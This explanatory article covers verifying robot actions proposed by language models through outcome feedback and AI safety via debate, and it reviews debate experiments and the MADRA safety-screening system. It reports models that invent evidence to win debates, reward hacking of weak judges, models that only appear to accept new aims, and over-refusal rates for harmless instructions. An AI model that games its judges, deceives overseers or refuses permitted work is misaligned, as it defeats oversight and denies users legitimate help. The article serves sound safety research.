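# Using physical feedback to check a language model's predictions about actions

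## What is being checked when a language model proposes an action

Language models are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to produce more of it. Robotics researchers have recently also used them to choose a robot's next action. Suppose a robot is standing in front of a closed door, and a language model receives a description of the scene and a request to get the robot into the next room. It outputs "Press the handle down and pull; the door will open." This sentence contains both an instruction and a prediction, and whoever is responsible for the robot needs a way to check whether they are right. Some methods examine the sentence, while others observe the door.

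### Five claims in one sentence

Anyone who acts on a model's sentence telling a robot to press a door handle and pull accepts five things: that the door is as the model describes it (a lever handle, hinges that let it swing towards the robot, no lock in the way), that pressing and pulling is the right action, that this particular robot can do it, that the door will then open, and that somebody wants the door open. Some of these can be true while others are false, but usually they are all true or all false, which makes it easy to treat the sentence as a single claim.

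An error in the model's description of the door often makes the later steps fail, since a locked door stays shut however well the robot pulls. But if someone has taped the latch back, the handle releases nothing, so the model's description of the mechanism is false, and the door still opens when the robot pulls.

A language model can describe a door correctly and still choose the wrong action. Some heavy doors have a lever to release the latch and a fixed bar beside it for pulling. If a robot pulls on the lever instead of the bar, the door opens as the model predicted, but the lever gets a little looser each time.

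Whether a robot can carry out a proposed action depends on its body and where it stands. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) divides going through a door into approaching, grasping and unlatching, swinging the panel open, and walking through, and the approach differs with the type of door. The robot may stand square to a push door, but a pull door swings towards it, so a good stance is off to the handle side with the feet staggered and out of the way. A robot standing squarely in front of a pull door cannot follow advice to open it, though a person given the same advice would step aside without thinking.

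The prediction can also be wrong when everything else is right. Suppose the lever, hinges and lock are as the model described, pressing the lever and pulling is the right action, and the robot does both without trouble. The door still sticks in its frame because damp weather has swollen the wood. The model predicted that the first pull would open the door, but it would take a second, harder one.

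Or the door opens exactly as predicted and lets out a cat that its owner wanted to keep in.

A camera can show that a door handle is a lever, but *DoorBot* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025), a study of a robot that opens doors on a university campus, points out that images do not show internal mechanisms or unexpected resistance. The robot may have to find out by touch whether to push or pull, or which way the handle turns.

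Researchers who study robot failures tend to use broader categories. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) separates planning errors, where the system breaks the task into the wrong steps, from execution errors, where the robot fails to complete a step. Its planning errors include a wrong object, a wrong order, a missing step and steps that contradict each other. Its execution errors include a gripper that reaches the right place but never closes. The division is useful because the two kinds of error need different repairs. If the plan is to pull before releasing the latch, the robot needs a new plan, but if the gripper slides off the handle, the robot needs to try again. Both lists take the instruction as given, so neither covers faults in the instruction itself.

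### How words become movement

In *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, Wentworth (2023) criticizes people who experiment with language models for confusing words about an event with the event itself. In his example, a user types that he needs to shut the model down, and the model replies that this is fine. Nobody has tried to shut anything down, so the reply doesn't show what the system would do if somebody did. Wentworth accepts that a plan in words connects to the world once it ends in calls to software that does something physical. There are two main ways to make this connection in robots.

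In one of them the language model serves as a planner: it chooses among skills, which are ready-made movement routines that it can call by name. The robot that Wang and colleagues built has six, namely approach, grasp, unlock a lever, unlock a knob, open, and traverse. "Press the handle down and pull" would come out as grasp, unlock a lever, open. (In their own system a hand-written table of states and transitions picks the next skill. For comparison they put a vision-language model, which takes images together with text and answers in text, in the same role.)

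A planner can take the robot's limits into account when it chooses. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, start from the fact that language models do not observe what their words lead to. A model that receives a request for help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner in a room that has none. Their system, SayCan, therefore restricts the model to a fixed list of skills, each with a short description, and computes two numbers for every skill on it. The language model supplies the probability that the description is the right next step for the instruction. A separate learned function supplies the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current state. SayCan multiplies the two, and the robot executes the skill with the largest product:

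chance that the skill advances the task ∝ (chance that it succeeds from here) × (chance that it is the right next step)

Suppose "pull the door open" scores 0.6 as a next step but only 0.1 for success, because the gripper is not yet on the handle. The product is 0.06. If "grasp the handle" scores 0.3 and 0.8, its product is 0.24, so the robot grasps the handle first.

The function that estimates the chance of success learned from past attempts, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Ahn and colleagues had human raters judge success from video, and two out of three had to agree. Past results therefore influence the planner's choice before the robot has touched this particular door. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, that SayCan uses feasibility to guide selection but does not verify completion. After each skill, it adds the skill's name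 to the text and chooses again. The new success estimates depend on the robot's new state, but the text lists "grasp the handle" as a step taken even if the gripper missed the handle.

The other arrangement has no list of skills. A policy is a learned program that turns what a robot senses into movements, and some policies also take language as input. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), another survey, says these vision-language-action models usually have one part that encodes the camera image and the instruction, and a second part, the action head, that maps that encoding to motor commands. RT-2 outputs its actions as text tokens, the same units it would use to write a sentence. But the model doesn't have to produce a sentence about the door, so a checker has very little to read. According to *Weights or Skills?*, nobody can edit or audit what such a model has learned once training is over.

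Many systems combine a planner with policies that produce motor actions. In SayCan, the language model chooses among skills that are themselves policies. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) studies misalignment between the two stages of such a system. Its planner outputs waypoints, each with a target configuration, a gripper setting and a duration, and a second network turns each waypoint into a series of motor actions. If the stages are misaligned, a checker can approve a good plan and the arm can still do something else.

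Any of these systems can run with or without feedback. A robot runs open loop if it chooses the sequence grasp, unlock and open at the start and carries it out regardless of what happens. Control is closed loop when observations made during the task change the next action, for instance when the gripper's sensors detect that it has missed the handle and the robot grasps again. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from training, which uses records of earlier attempts to change the model's parameters for later decisions. In closed-loop control, a new observation can change the robot's next action without changing the model. The same observation, such as a door that stays shut, can be used both to choose the next action and to train the model later.

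### Four ways of checking

A verifier is any model, program or person that accepts, rejects or scores a proposed action or its result. Under this definition, a janitor watching the robot can be a verifier. Many researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), verifiers are language models that score solutions. The most important difference between verifiers is what they can observe.

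A proposed action may be checked only by argument. One model proposes pulling the door, another objects that it opens away from the robot, and a person decides which has the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models by having them compete in this way. If nobody looks at the door again, this is text-only verification, which means checking a proposed action by reading and arguing about its description, with no new observation of the world. It takes few resources and breaks nothing, and it can expose a plan that has the robot pull before it releases the latch. But if the description leaves out the tape on the latch, the participants can't discover it.

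The robot can also try the action while somebody observes the result. Outcome feedback is information about what happened in the world after an action, such as whether the door opened. Using it requires deciding what counts as success. Wang and colleagues count a door as open when it has swung past 45 degrees. Gao and colleagues, whose recurring example is a robot told to wash a cup, say that successful washing motions do not establish that the cup is clean, and that cleanliness needs its own observable test. Similarly, a robot can fully carry out a motor command to pull a door even if the door does not move.

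Often nobody is there to see the result of an action, but a model can judge it from camera images. Pacaud and colleagues trained a model that receives the task, a description of one step, and images from before and after the step, and answers whether the step succeeded. The model also checks plans before anything moves, using the instruction, the plan and an image of the starting scene. This is close to text-only verification with a photograph added. When the model judges a finished step, it has new evidence about the world, but whoever relies on it may see only its verdict, which can be wrong.

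The remaining way is to predict the result without relying on the language model's own sentence. A world model is a learned model that predicts the next state of the surroundings from the current state and an action. In *EmbodiedSkills* (2026), a policy proposes candidate actions, separately trained models predict and score their results, and comparing those predictions helps select the action the robot executes. For the door, such a system would predict the effects of pushing and pulling, then prefer whichever it predicts will leave the door open. A mistake at this stage wastes only computing time. However, this method only compares predictions, and, as Gao and colleagues stress, establishing what actually happened takes new observations.

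Of the five claims, outcome feedback most directly tests the prediction that the door will open. When the door opens, people usually also take this as a sign that the model described the door correctly and reasoned soundly. Outcome feedback used this way is indirect feedback, because it serves as evidence about the plan or reasoning behind an action without inspecting either. With the taped latch, for example, the open door would count in favour of a false description. Uesato and colleagues draw a related distinction for maths problems between outcome-based feedback on the final answer and process-based feedback on each step of the reasoning, because a model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that outcome rewards do not show which step caused success or failure.

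### Why the result matters for oversight

Oversight means that people notice when an AI system goes wrong and can correct it. This is difficult when they cannot follow what the system is doing, and Irving and colleagues rank tasks by this difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. They can judge other tasks that they cannot perform, such as making a robot do a backflip through controls that no human would find natural. It is harder still to oversee answers and behaviour that people cannot judge even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle to spot.

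Much of what a robot does at a door is, like a backflip, easier to judge than to describe. Hardly anyone could write down the joint movements that turn a stiff lever, or tell whether a list of them is correct, but anyone can see whether the door is open. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues based a training method on this difference. Non-experts watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair without having to explain how to move. A program learned a reward function, which is a rule for scoring behaviour, from their choices, and the system then trained to score well by it.

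In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. They make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. If a model answers "no" to "Is this door locked?", assessing the answer is about as hard as answering the question, unless somebody tries the handle. Leike and colleagues expect the assumption to hold again if the user also asks for an explanation, since explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Trying the handle is another remedy, and it may help a person who cannot assess the reasoning but can see the result.

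This helps only if the person looks at the right thing in time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf, while they run, because their errors can be damaging or irreversible and reviewing outputs does not reliably catch them. For the robot, that would mean watching the arm during the pull as well as the door afterwards. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants supervising software agents ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misinterpreted the evidence they had. An overseer who sees the door open and concludes that the model was right about the latch makes a similar mistake.

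## Debate about a robot's next action

Irving and colleagues proposed debate for questions whose answers people cannot check for themselves. The two debaters should be about equally skilled, and the judge is a person or a weaker model standing in for a person. Irving and colleagues compare the method to Go. A novice watching two strong players cannot tell whether a given move was good, but can count the score at the end, which is some evidence of how good the moves were.

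### The rules of the game

The simplest version has five steps:

1. Both models receive the same question.
2. Each model states an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One model's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each model to win as often as it can.

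The judge might be instructed to choose the model that made the most useful true statement. Nobody assigns sides, so neither model has to defend an answer it has reason to believe is false.

The method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model that lies gives its opponent an easy win, and both models do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

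A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. One model answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither model brings up separate points, such as the merits of beaches, and a model that switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. The judge sees one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, but at each fork a model picked the branch where it expected its opponent to be weakest.

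Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. A judge program limited to quick checks can handle problems in the class NP on its own, because their solutions are quick to check once somebody supplies them. If the same program judges a debate between perfect players, it can handle PSPACE, which contains every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computation takes. The analogy is imperfect because real models do not debate perfectly, and human judges get tired and do not check answers as consistently as a program.

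### One debate per action

The paper briefly discusses robots in its list of extensions. A system that operates a robot has to produce a sequence of actions, and it can compute each action only after the robot has taken the previous one. Irving and colleagues conclude that such a system needs one debate per action. At the door, the models would debate whether to grasp the handle, the robot would try to grasp it, and the models would then debate whether to press it down. The second debate can begin with a new camera image, which may show that the gripper missed.

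Debate is a training method, and Irving and colleagues say that after training it is enough to compute the action without debating it. Under the rules, the judge picks a winner based on the question, the answers and the statements, before the robot has moved. If the action then fails, for example because a door stays shut, the rules include no way to withdraw the reward.

A policy that sends several motor commands a second cannot wait for a debate before each one, so a skill such as "grasp the handle" is a more realistic unit to debate. Debating each skill is still slow. In *Beyond Single Models* (2025), several language models discussed ambiguous requests to a robot, and the discussion added 22.5 to 28.1 seconds. At that rate, debating the three skills needed to open a door would take more than a minute.

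### Evidence that cannot be a lie

A question may include more material than a judge can take in, such as a ten-gigapixel image. Irving and colleagues let the debaters reveal small parts of it, provided that what they reveal cannot be a lie. They point out that two models cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the coin. After each model has given its answer, no further statement makes either answer harder to defend. Lying is then as easy as telling the truth, so the central claim fails.

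The one experiment with machine players in "AI Safety via Debate" shows how much a judge can learn from a little trustworthy evidence. The judge was a program trained to recognize handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two players saw the whole image. One claimed the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could choose but not alter. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time after a six-pixel debate. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

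Most of the successful lies were of a few kinds, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues suspect this was because their rules let players reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest player could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had a line. The judge saw only genuine pixels but still chose the wrong digit because the rules excluded the evidence that would have settled the question.

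Whether a door opens towards the robot depends on its hinges, and a judge who cannot see them cannot settle the question from the debaters' arguments alone. A debate about whether to pull or push the door therefore has to end in something that the judge can observe or the robot can try. The judge also has to receive the observation directly, for example as an unaltered patch of the current camera image or a force sensor reading, rather than through a debater's description.

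In the paper, debaters reveal parts of something that already exists, such as a picture or a web page. A trial pull on the door creates new evidence, but it may also let the cat escape.

### Pull or push, with and without a look

In this invented example, a robot stands at a closed door. The judge has a written description, "grey door, lever handle on the right". The two debaters, Pull and Push, also have the images from the robot's camera.

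One model, Pull, answers that the robot should press the lever and pull. The other, Push, answers that it should press the lever and push, and gives the well-informed-sounding reason that the door leads to a stairwell and doors on escape routes usually open in the direction of escape. Pull replies that hinge knuckles, the small metal barrels around the hinge pin, are visible along the left edge, and that an ordinary door swings towards the side its knuckles are on. Push could dispute this rule, but the judge can check it on a door at home, so Push instead claims that the thing along the left edge is a rubber seal. The two models now disagree about whether one small patch of the picture shows metal or rubber.

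Suppose first that the judge can get that patch straight from the camera. It shows a steel barrel with a pin through it, and Pull wins. The judge did not need to know anything about fire regulations. If the patch is too dark to make out, the judge can have the robot press the lever and pull gently for a few centimetres. If the door comes towards the robot, Pull wins again. (If it doesn't move, the result is harder to read, since a locked door resists a pull too.)

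Now suppose that only the debaters can see the camera image and that the robot may not touch the door until the debate is over. The models make the same opening statements. Pull adds that the barrel has three screws beside it, and Push adds that the seal is black and slightly torn at the bottom. Both descriptions are detailed, but one is made up and the judge can't tell which. Further rounds only add more details that the judge can't check. The judge therefore relies on what stairwell doors are usually like and wrongly picks Push. Because this is training, Push is rewarded for inventing a seal and becomes a little more likely to invent one next time.

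The judge doesn't have to check every claim. Irving and colleagues also built a website for a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is to a judge who cannot see it. Each player may reveal a single pixel to the judge. If one player states a pixel's colour and the opponent knows the claim is false, the opponent can reveal that pixel and win, so leaving it covered implies agreement. Irving and colleagues tested the game only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play. A trial pull could work the same way. If both debaters expect the judge to order one whenever they disagree about the hinges, they have reason to describe the hinges correctly even when the judge doesn't order one.

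### A gripper that may slip

Some disputes are about how a long process will turn out. For example, the debaters may agree that the robot should pull but disagree about whether the gripper will still be on the lever when the door is open. They could settle this by running a simulation, if the judge had time to check it.

For simulations without randomness, Irving and colleagues give a protocol that repeatedly halves the part of the simulation in dispute. Suppose the simulator divides the pull into 1,024 steps of a hundredth of a second. The model that makes the prediction, the claimant, states where the gripper and the door will be at step 512 and at the end. If the prediction is false, one of the halves must contain an error, and the opposing model, the challenger, names that half. The claimant then states the positions at the middle of that half, and the challenger chooses again. After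 ten halvings, they disagree about a single step. The judge checks only whether the positions and forces at the start of that step would put the gripper where the claimant says it will be a hundredth of a second later. A claimant that always tells the truth cannot lose, because neither half ever contains an error.

The protocol fails when each step is partly random. Suppose the pull has 100 steps and a worn gripper has a 5% chance of slipping at each. The claimant wants the judge to approve the pull, so it presents a run in which the gripper holds every time. The challenger cannot fault any step, because the gripper is 95% likely to hold at each one. A judge who checks one step therefore finds nothing wrong and lets the robot pull, even though the chance that the gripper holds through all 100 steps is only about 0.6% (0.95^100).

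Irving and colleagues discuss some solutions but find none satisfactory and leave the problem open. The question could fix the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates all its chance events. This would make the simulation deterministic again, but they doubt that practical models could learn to play the resulting game, especially where small differences grow quickly. A real gripper also has no seed to fix. Alternatively, the challenger could show that the claimant's run was lucky by presenting a second, equally plausible run in which the gripper slips at step 12. However, a dishonest challenger could do the same to a good prediction, because even an excellent gripper slips in some plausible run.

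### Letting the judge query the world

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers a partial solution. The original theory of debate allowed debaters unlimited computing power, whereas this paper seeks protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than it would to do the task itself. The debaters and the judge can also query an oracle, an outside source that answers yes or no and whose workings none of them can inspect. The oracle mainly represents human judgement, but the paper's definition also covers search results and "observations from a camera or sensor", so a physical measurement could in principle serve as the oracle.

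In the first version of the debate, the source always gives the same answer to the same query. The claimant writes out its whole computation, the challenger points to one step, and the judge checks that step. To make lying harder, the debaters and the judge may cross-examine by questioning separate copies of a model that have not seen the rest of the debate. For a computation of *T* steps with queries of length *l*, the debaters' work grows in proportion to *T* log *T* and the judge's to *l* log *T*. The judge makes the same number of queries however long the computation is, so it would need only a few real sensor readings to settle a dispute about a plan that relies on hundreds.

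For random steps, the claimant states a probability instead of an outcome, for example that the gripper holds at step 40 with a probability of 95%. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of their sum determines whether the gripper holds in this run. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so the claimant can no longer pick a lucky run. If the challenger disputes the 95%, it stops the debate. The judge then queries the source about that step many times and compares how often the gripper holds with the claimant's figure.

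Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that with this protocol the judge accepts a true claim at least three times in five and a false one at most two times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority widens the gap. The number of queries grows with the square of a quantity *K*, which limits how sensitive the final result may be to errors in single steps:

change in the probability of the final result < *K* × largest change in the probability of any single answer

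An ordinary pull can have a very large *K*. Suppose it takes 100 steps and fails if the gripper slips even once. With a slip rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, the pull succeeds about 90% of the time, and with 2 in 1,000, about 82%. Changing the slip rate by 0.001 at each step changes the probability of success by about 0.086, so *K* is at least 86. Its square is over 7,000, so checking all 100 steps would be less work for the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect a real saving only when *K* is small compared with the square root of the number of steps. A robot that detects a slip and grasps again is much less sensitive to single slips, so closed-loop control would make its plans easier to judge and more likely to work.

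The published protocol also requires many samples. The judge samples the disputed step 192*d*² log 100 times, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up, which is about 20 million samples even when *K* = 1. This figure is not a practical estimate, because the proof is about how the number of samples grows, and a version checked by computer uses different constants. Still, a simulator can run millions of queries, while pulling a real door that many times is impractical.

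Physical trials also fit the proof's assumptions poorly. Repeated queries have to give independent answers with the same probabilities, but an opened door must be closed again before the next trial, and each pull wears the latch a little. The debaters also have to predict the source's answers very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede may be too much to assume. The proof allows the source to be noisy but not consistently wrong, like a camera that makes every shiny black seal look like metal. They list this among their open problems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a follow-up on computations that query an outside source, removes the opponent, so a single model has to convince the judge.

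### What the training could guarantee

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer could claim if all of this worked. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The paper's safety case concerns an AI agent that does research inside a sealed-off data centre, and its core claim is that debate training can put an upper limit on the share of wrong outputs.

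The limit depends on several assumptions. Training must bring both models close to their best play, and neither model may hold back good arguments during training to avoid learning to use them. The human judgements must be mostly right. The protocol must also prevent a model from winning with an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can find with its available computing power. To maintain the limit, the developer would keep training the agent while it works, using debates on questions such as whether an action was the right next one. Buhl and colleagues say the argument is "not that strong with current techniques".

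Even a perfect version of debate would limit how often the agent is wrong, but not how bad its worst mistake is. The argument therefore applies only to low-stakes settings, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. A robot that opens 200 doors a day with an error limit of 1 in 1,000 could make a mistake every five days. More training will correct a mistake like tugging at a locked door, but it can't undo the injury if the robot swings a heavy door into somebody on crutches.

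Buhl and colleagues say that two of their four main claims fail in high-stakes settings. The developer can no longer count on later training to correct a drift in behaviour, and a low error rate is no longer enough. They suggest debating several candidate actions before the agent carries one out, and expect this to help but not to solve the problem completely. For a robot opening a door, this would mean holding the debate before each pull, which brings back the minute-long delay.

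### Tests with weak judges

A judge who has good evidence may still fail to use it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles whose answers a computer can check. A strong model, the proposer, produced an answer. A second copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed answers without a critic, given only the proposer's defence. The judge could see the whole problem and answer in both conditions.

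Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores poorly. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the correct verdict had done their own checking.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking: without → with critic |
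|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. Judges approved wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it. The authors say that five pairs is a small sample, and the gain for the largest Qwen model fell to 7.3 points when they simplified the judge's instructions.

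Later rounds of argument had little effect on the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's opening reached the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99% of cases. If this result for code also holds for doors, Pull's remark about the hinges would account for most of the debate's effect on the judge, and the rest of the exchange could be left out.

The summary *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes two cases that show the difference between having evidence and using it. In one, a program failed to reject some impossible inputs. The critic named a small one, and the judge worked through it by hand and correctly changed its verdict on the program from right to wrong. In the other, the critic pointed out that a program gave a wrong result for the input zero. The judge had the code but didn't check it, and replied with a table that wrongly showed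 the program treating zero as a special case.

People may make better use of arguments than weak models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 participants on little-known scientific and technical subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Reading the debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one of the statements did not improve it. When models judged, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

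The gain for human judges is real, but 57.6% accuracy on a choice between two statements is little to rely on when choosing a robot's next action. Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate beat a single adviser when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without such a text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. A robot's camera image could serve as the hidden text if only the debaters have it and they can show the judge pieces of it.

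None of these researchers trained the debaters. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did so in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using competition-style maths problems. One model learned both to write solutions and to criticize them, while a weaker, fixed model acted as judge and assigned the reward. The main danger in such training is reward hacking, where a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Without a critic, this happened quickly, and the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one.

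The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, until Kenton and colleagues limited it to 150 words. They also trained a version in which a program compared each final answer with the correct one. That version reached 77.3%, better than either version with a judge, but they included it only as an upper bound, since debate is meant for tasks where nobody has the correct answers. Many robot tasks can be checked, however, because a camera can usually show whether the door is open after the robot has pulled.

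A limited search of preprints found no experiment that trained models adversarially to debate a physical robot's actions. The closest is *DSCD-Nav* (2026), a system for finding objects in three-dimensional environments. At each step, two agents discuss the same list of possible moves, cite what is visible in the scene, and revise their views before a third agent chooses the move. The two agents cooperate, and neither gains by catching the other's mistakes. The paper describes the cross-checking of individual actions as underexplored. In *Beyond Single Models*, the models discussed what a person's request meant, not what would happen if the robot carried it out. Discussion helped Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B but made Gemma2-9B, which had done well alone, perform worse. The paper suggests that the other models may have drawn it away from interpretations that were initially correct.

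## Checking a plan in words alone

Checking a plan in text alone takes little effort, so it matters how much it can verify before somebody has to look at the door. The best general argument for relying on words comes from a discussion about training safe AI systems, where robots were a side issue.

### The bet on language

The blog post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, which appeared no later than December 2019, raised a problem for safety methods such as debate. If developers train a model from the start only to win debates, it will probably be weaker than rival models trained on whatever data and tasks worked best. If they first build the strongest model they can and then retrain it to debate, the model may already have its own aims and only appear to accept new ones.

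Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that debate and amplification both depend on the assumption that a model can learn from language alone and still keep up with its rivals. In amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model. Hubinger thought the assumption was probably true, but that people who worked on these methods seldom stated it. He thought language has enough structure for a model to learn all the high-level thinking anyone could want. A model can't learn some things this way, such as fine-grained control, but he didn't expect people to care much about them. The goal was a system that answers questions, including how to build the next AI system.

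Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the debate proposal, doubted that predicting text and human demonstrations would be enough. He had no strong view on whether a model could manage with language data alone or would have to take in images and output motor commands. But he didn't see why debate or amplification had to assume that language data was enough, since developers could also train the same model on other kinds of data. Hubinger agreed that images could be added to the text, but he still saw a safety benefit in knowing exactly which behaviour would score best under the training objective.

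Hubinger discussed debate again in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, and said that the method is "only going to be able to solve these language problems". He left open whether answering questions would be enough in a competitive market.

Hubinger and Christiano disagreed about what a model can learn from which data. Checking a claim about one particular door is a different problem. High-level thinking is enough to choose between pushing and pulling, and fine-grained control is enough to judge how hard to press the lever, but neither is enough to determine whether somebody locked the door this morning. A model that had learned everything text can teach about doors would still have to guess. Christiano's suggestion helps more here, because a model that accepts images can at least be given a picture of the door.

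### Several models screen an instruction

Some safety questions can be answered without seeing the room, such as whether a robot should microwave a metal bowl. *MADRA* (Wang, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) presents a system for such cases, in which several language models discuss whether a household instruction is safe before a robot plans how to carry it out.

Three models, the debate agents, each read the instruction and give a verdict (safe or unsafe), the type of risk and a reason. Another model, the critical agent, gives no verdict of its own. It marks each answer from 0 to 100 on four points and combines the marks:

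score = 0.3 × logic + 0.3 × risks identified + 0.3 × evidence + 0.1 × clarity

The debate agents then see each other's answers, the scores and the critical agent's comments, and may revise their answers. The discussion ends when they all agree. If they still disagree after a fixed number of rounds, the majority decides.

In the paper's example, three agents assess an instruction to put a book in a microwave and turn it on. The first warns of fire, the second warns of damage to the book, and the third sees no danger. The critical agent scores them 80, 95 and 75. The third agent then changes its answer to "unsafe", partly because it finds the others more reasonable and partly, by its own account, to get a higher score.

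The mark for evidence is meant to stop the agents from assuming hazards that aren't in the instruction, such as a broken wire. Without it, a cautious model can find a reason to refuse almost anything. But it also lowers the score of a correct guess about the room. Suppose one agent objects to the instruction "open the cellar door" because a child may be standing behind it. The critical agent might give this objection 80 for logic, 90 for risks, 20 for evidence and 90 for clarity, which comes to 66. An agent that calls the instruction harmless might get 85, 70, 90 and 90, which comes to 82.5, and so score higher even if there is a child behind the door.

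The system's "debate" differs from the training game that Irving and colleagues proposed. Nobody trains the models, so the outcome of one discussion doesn't change how they behave in the next. The discussion also isn't zero-sum, since an agent can raise its score by agreeing with the others. The agents agreed before any discussion in 62% of cases and within three rounds in 95%.

To test the system, Wang, Zhao and Zhang wrote 800 instructions for VirtualHome, a simulated household. Half are unsafe, and the other half are harmless but worded much like unsafe ones, such as microwaving a ceramic bowl instead of a metal one. They could therefore count both how often dangerous instructions were accepted and how often harmless ones were refused. The table compares a model on its own, the same model prompted to reason about safety, and the full discussion.

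| Model | Unsafe instructions rejected: alone / safety prompt / discussion | Harmless instructions rejected: alone / safety prompt / discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.3% / 80.7% / 92.1% | 1.5% / 45.6% / 28.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62.3% / 90.7% / 90.7% | 0.5% / 33.6% / 7.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.4% / 90.1% / 91.2% | 0.0% / 31.5% / 8.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% / 92.9% / 96.8% | 0.0% / 23.8% / 15.3% |

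A safety prompt already catches most of the dangerous instructions. The main benefit of the discussion is fewer refusals of harmless ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the discussion catches no more dangerous instructions than the prompt, but it leads to less than a quarter as many needless refusals.

The share of harmless instructions the system refuses depends heavily on the set-up. Elsewhere in the paper it is 6.8% in one configuration and 29.5% in another, and some comparisons used GPT-4o-mini to save money. In VirtualHome, with the same strong team, GPT-3.5 as critical agent caught 93.5% of unsafe instructions and refused 12.2% of harmless ones, while GPT-4o caught 92.0% and refused 29.5%. These results don't support the paper's claim that a weak critical agent makes a strong team much worse.

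None of these verdicts was tested physically. A rejection counts as correct if it matches the instruction's label, and the labels come from people who also judged by reading. Experts who reclassified the risks without seeing the original labels agreed with them 92.3% of the time. The robot carried out accepted instructions only in simulators, where success meant finishing the task. If a simulated robot failed to pick up a watering can because it hadn't found the can first, another model corrected the plan. That correction helped with later plans, but it wasn't passed back to the agents that had judged the instruction safe.

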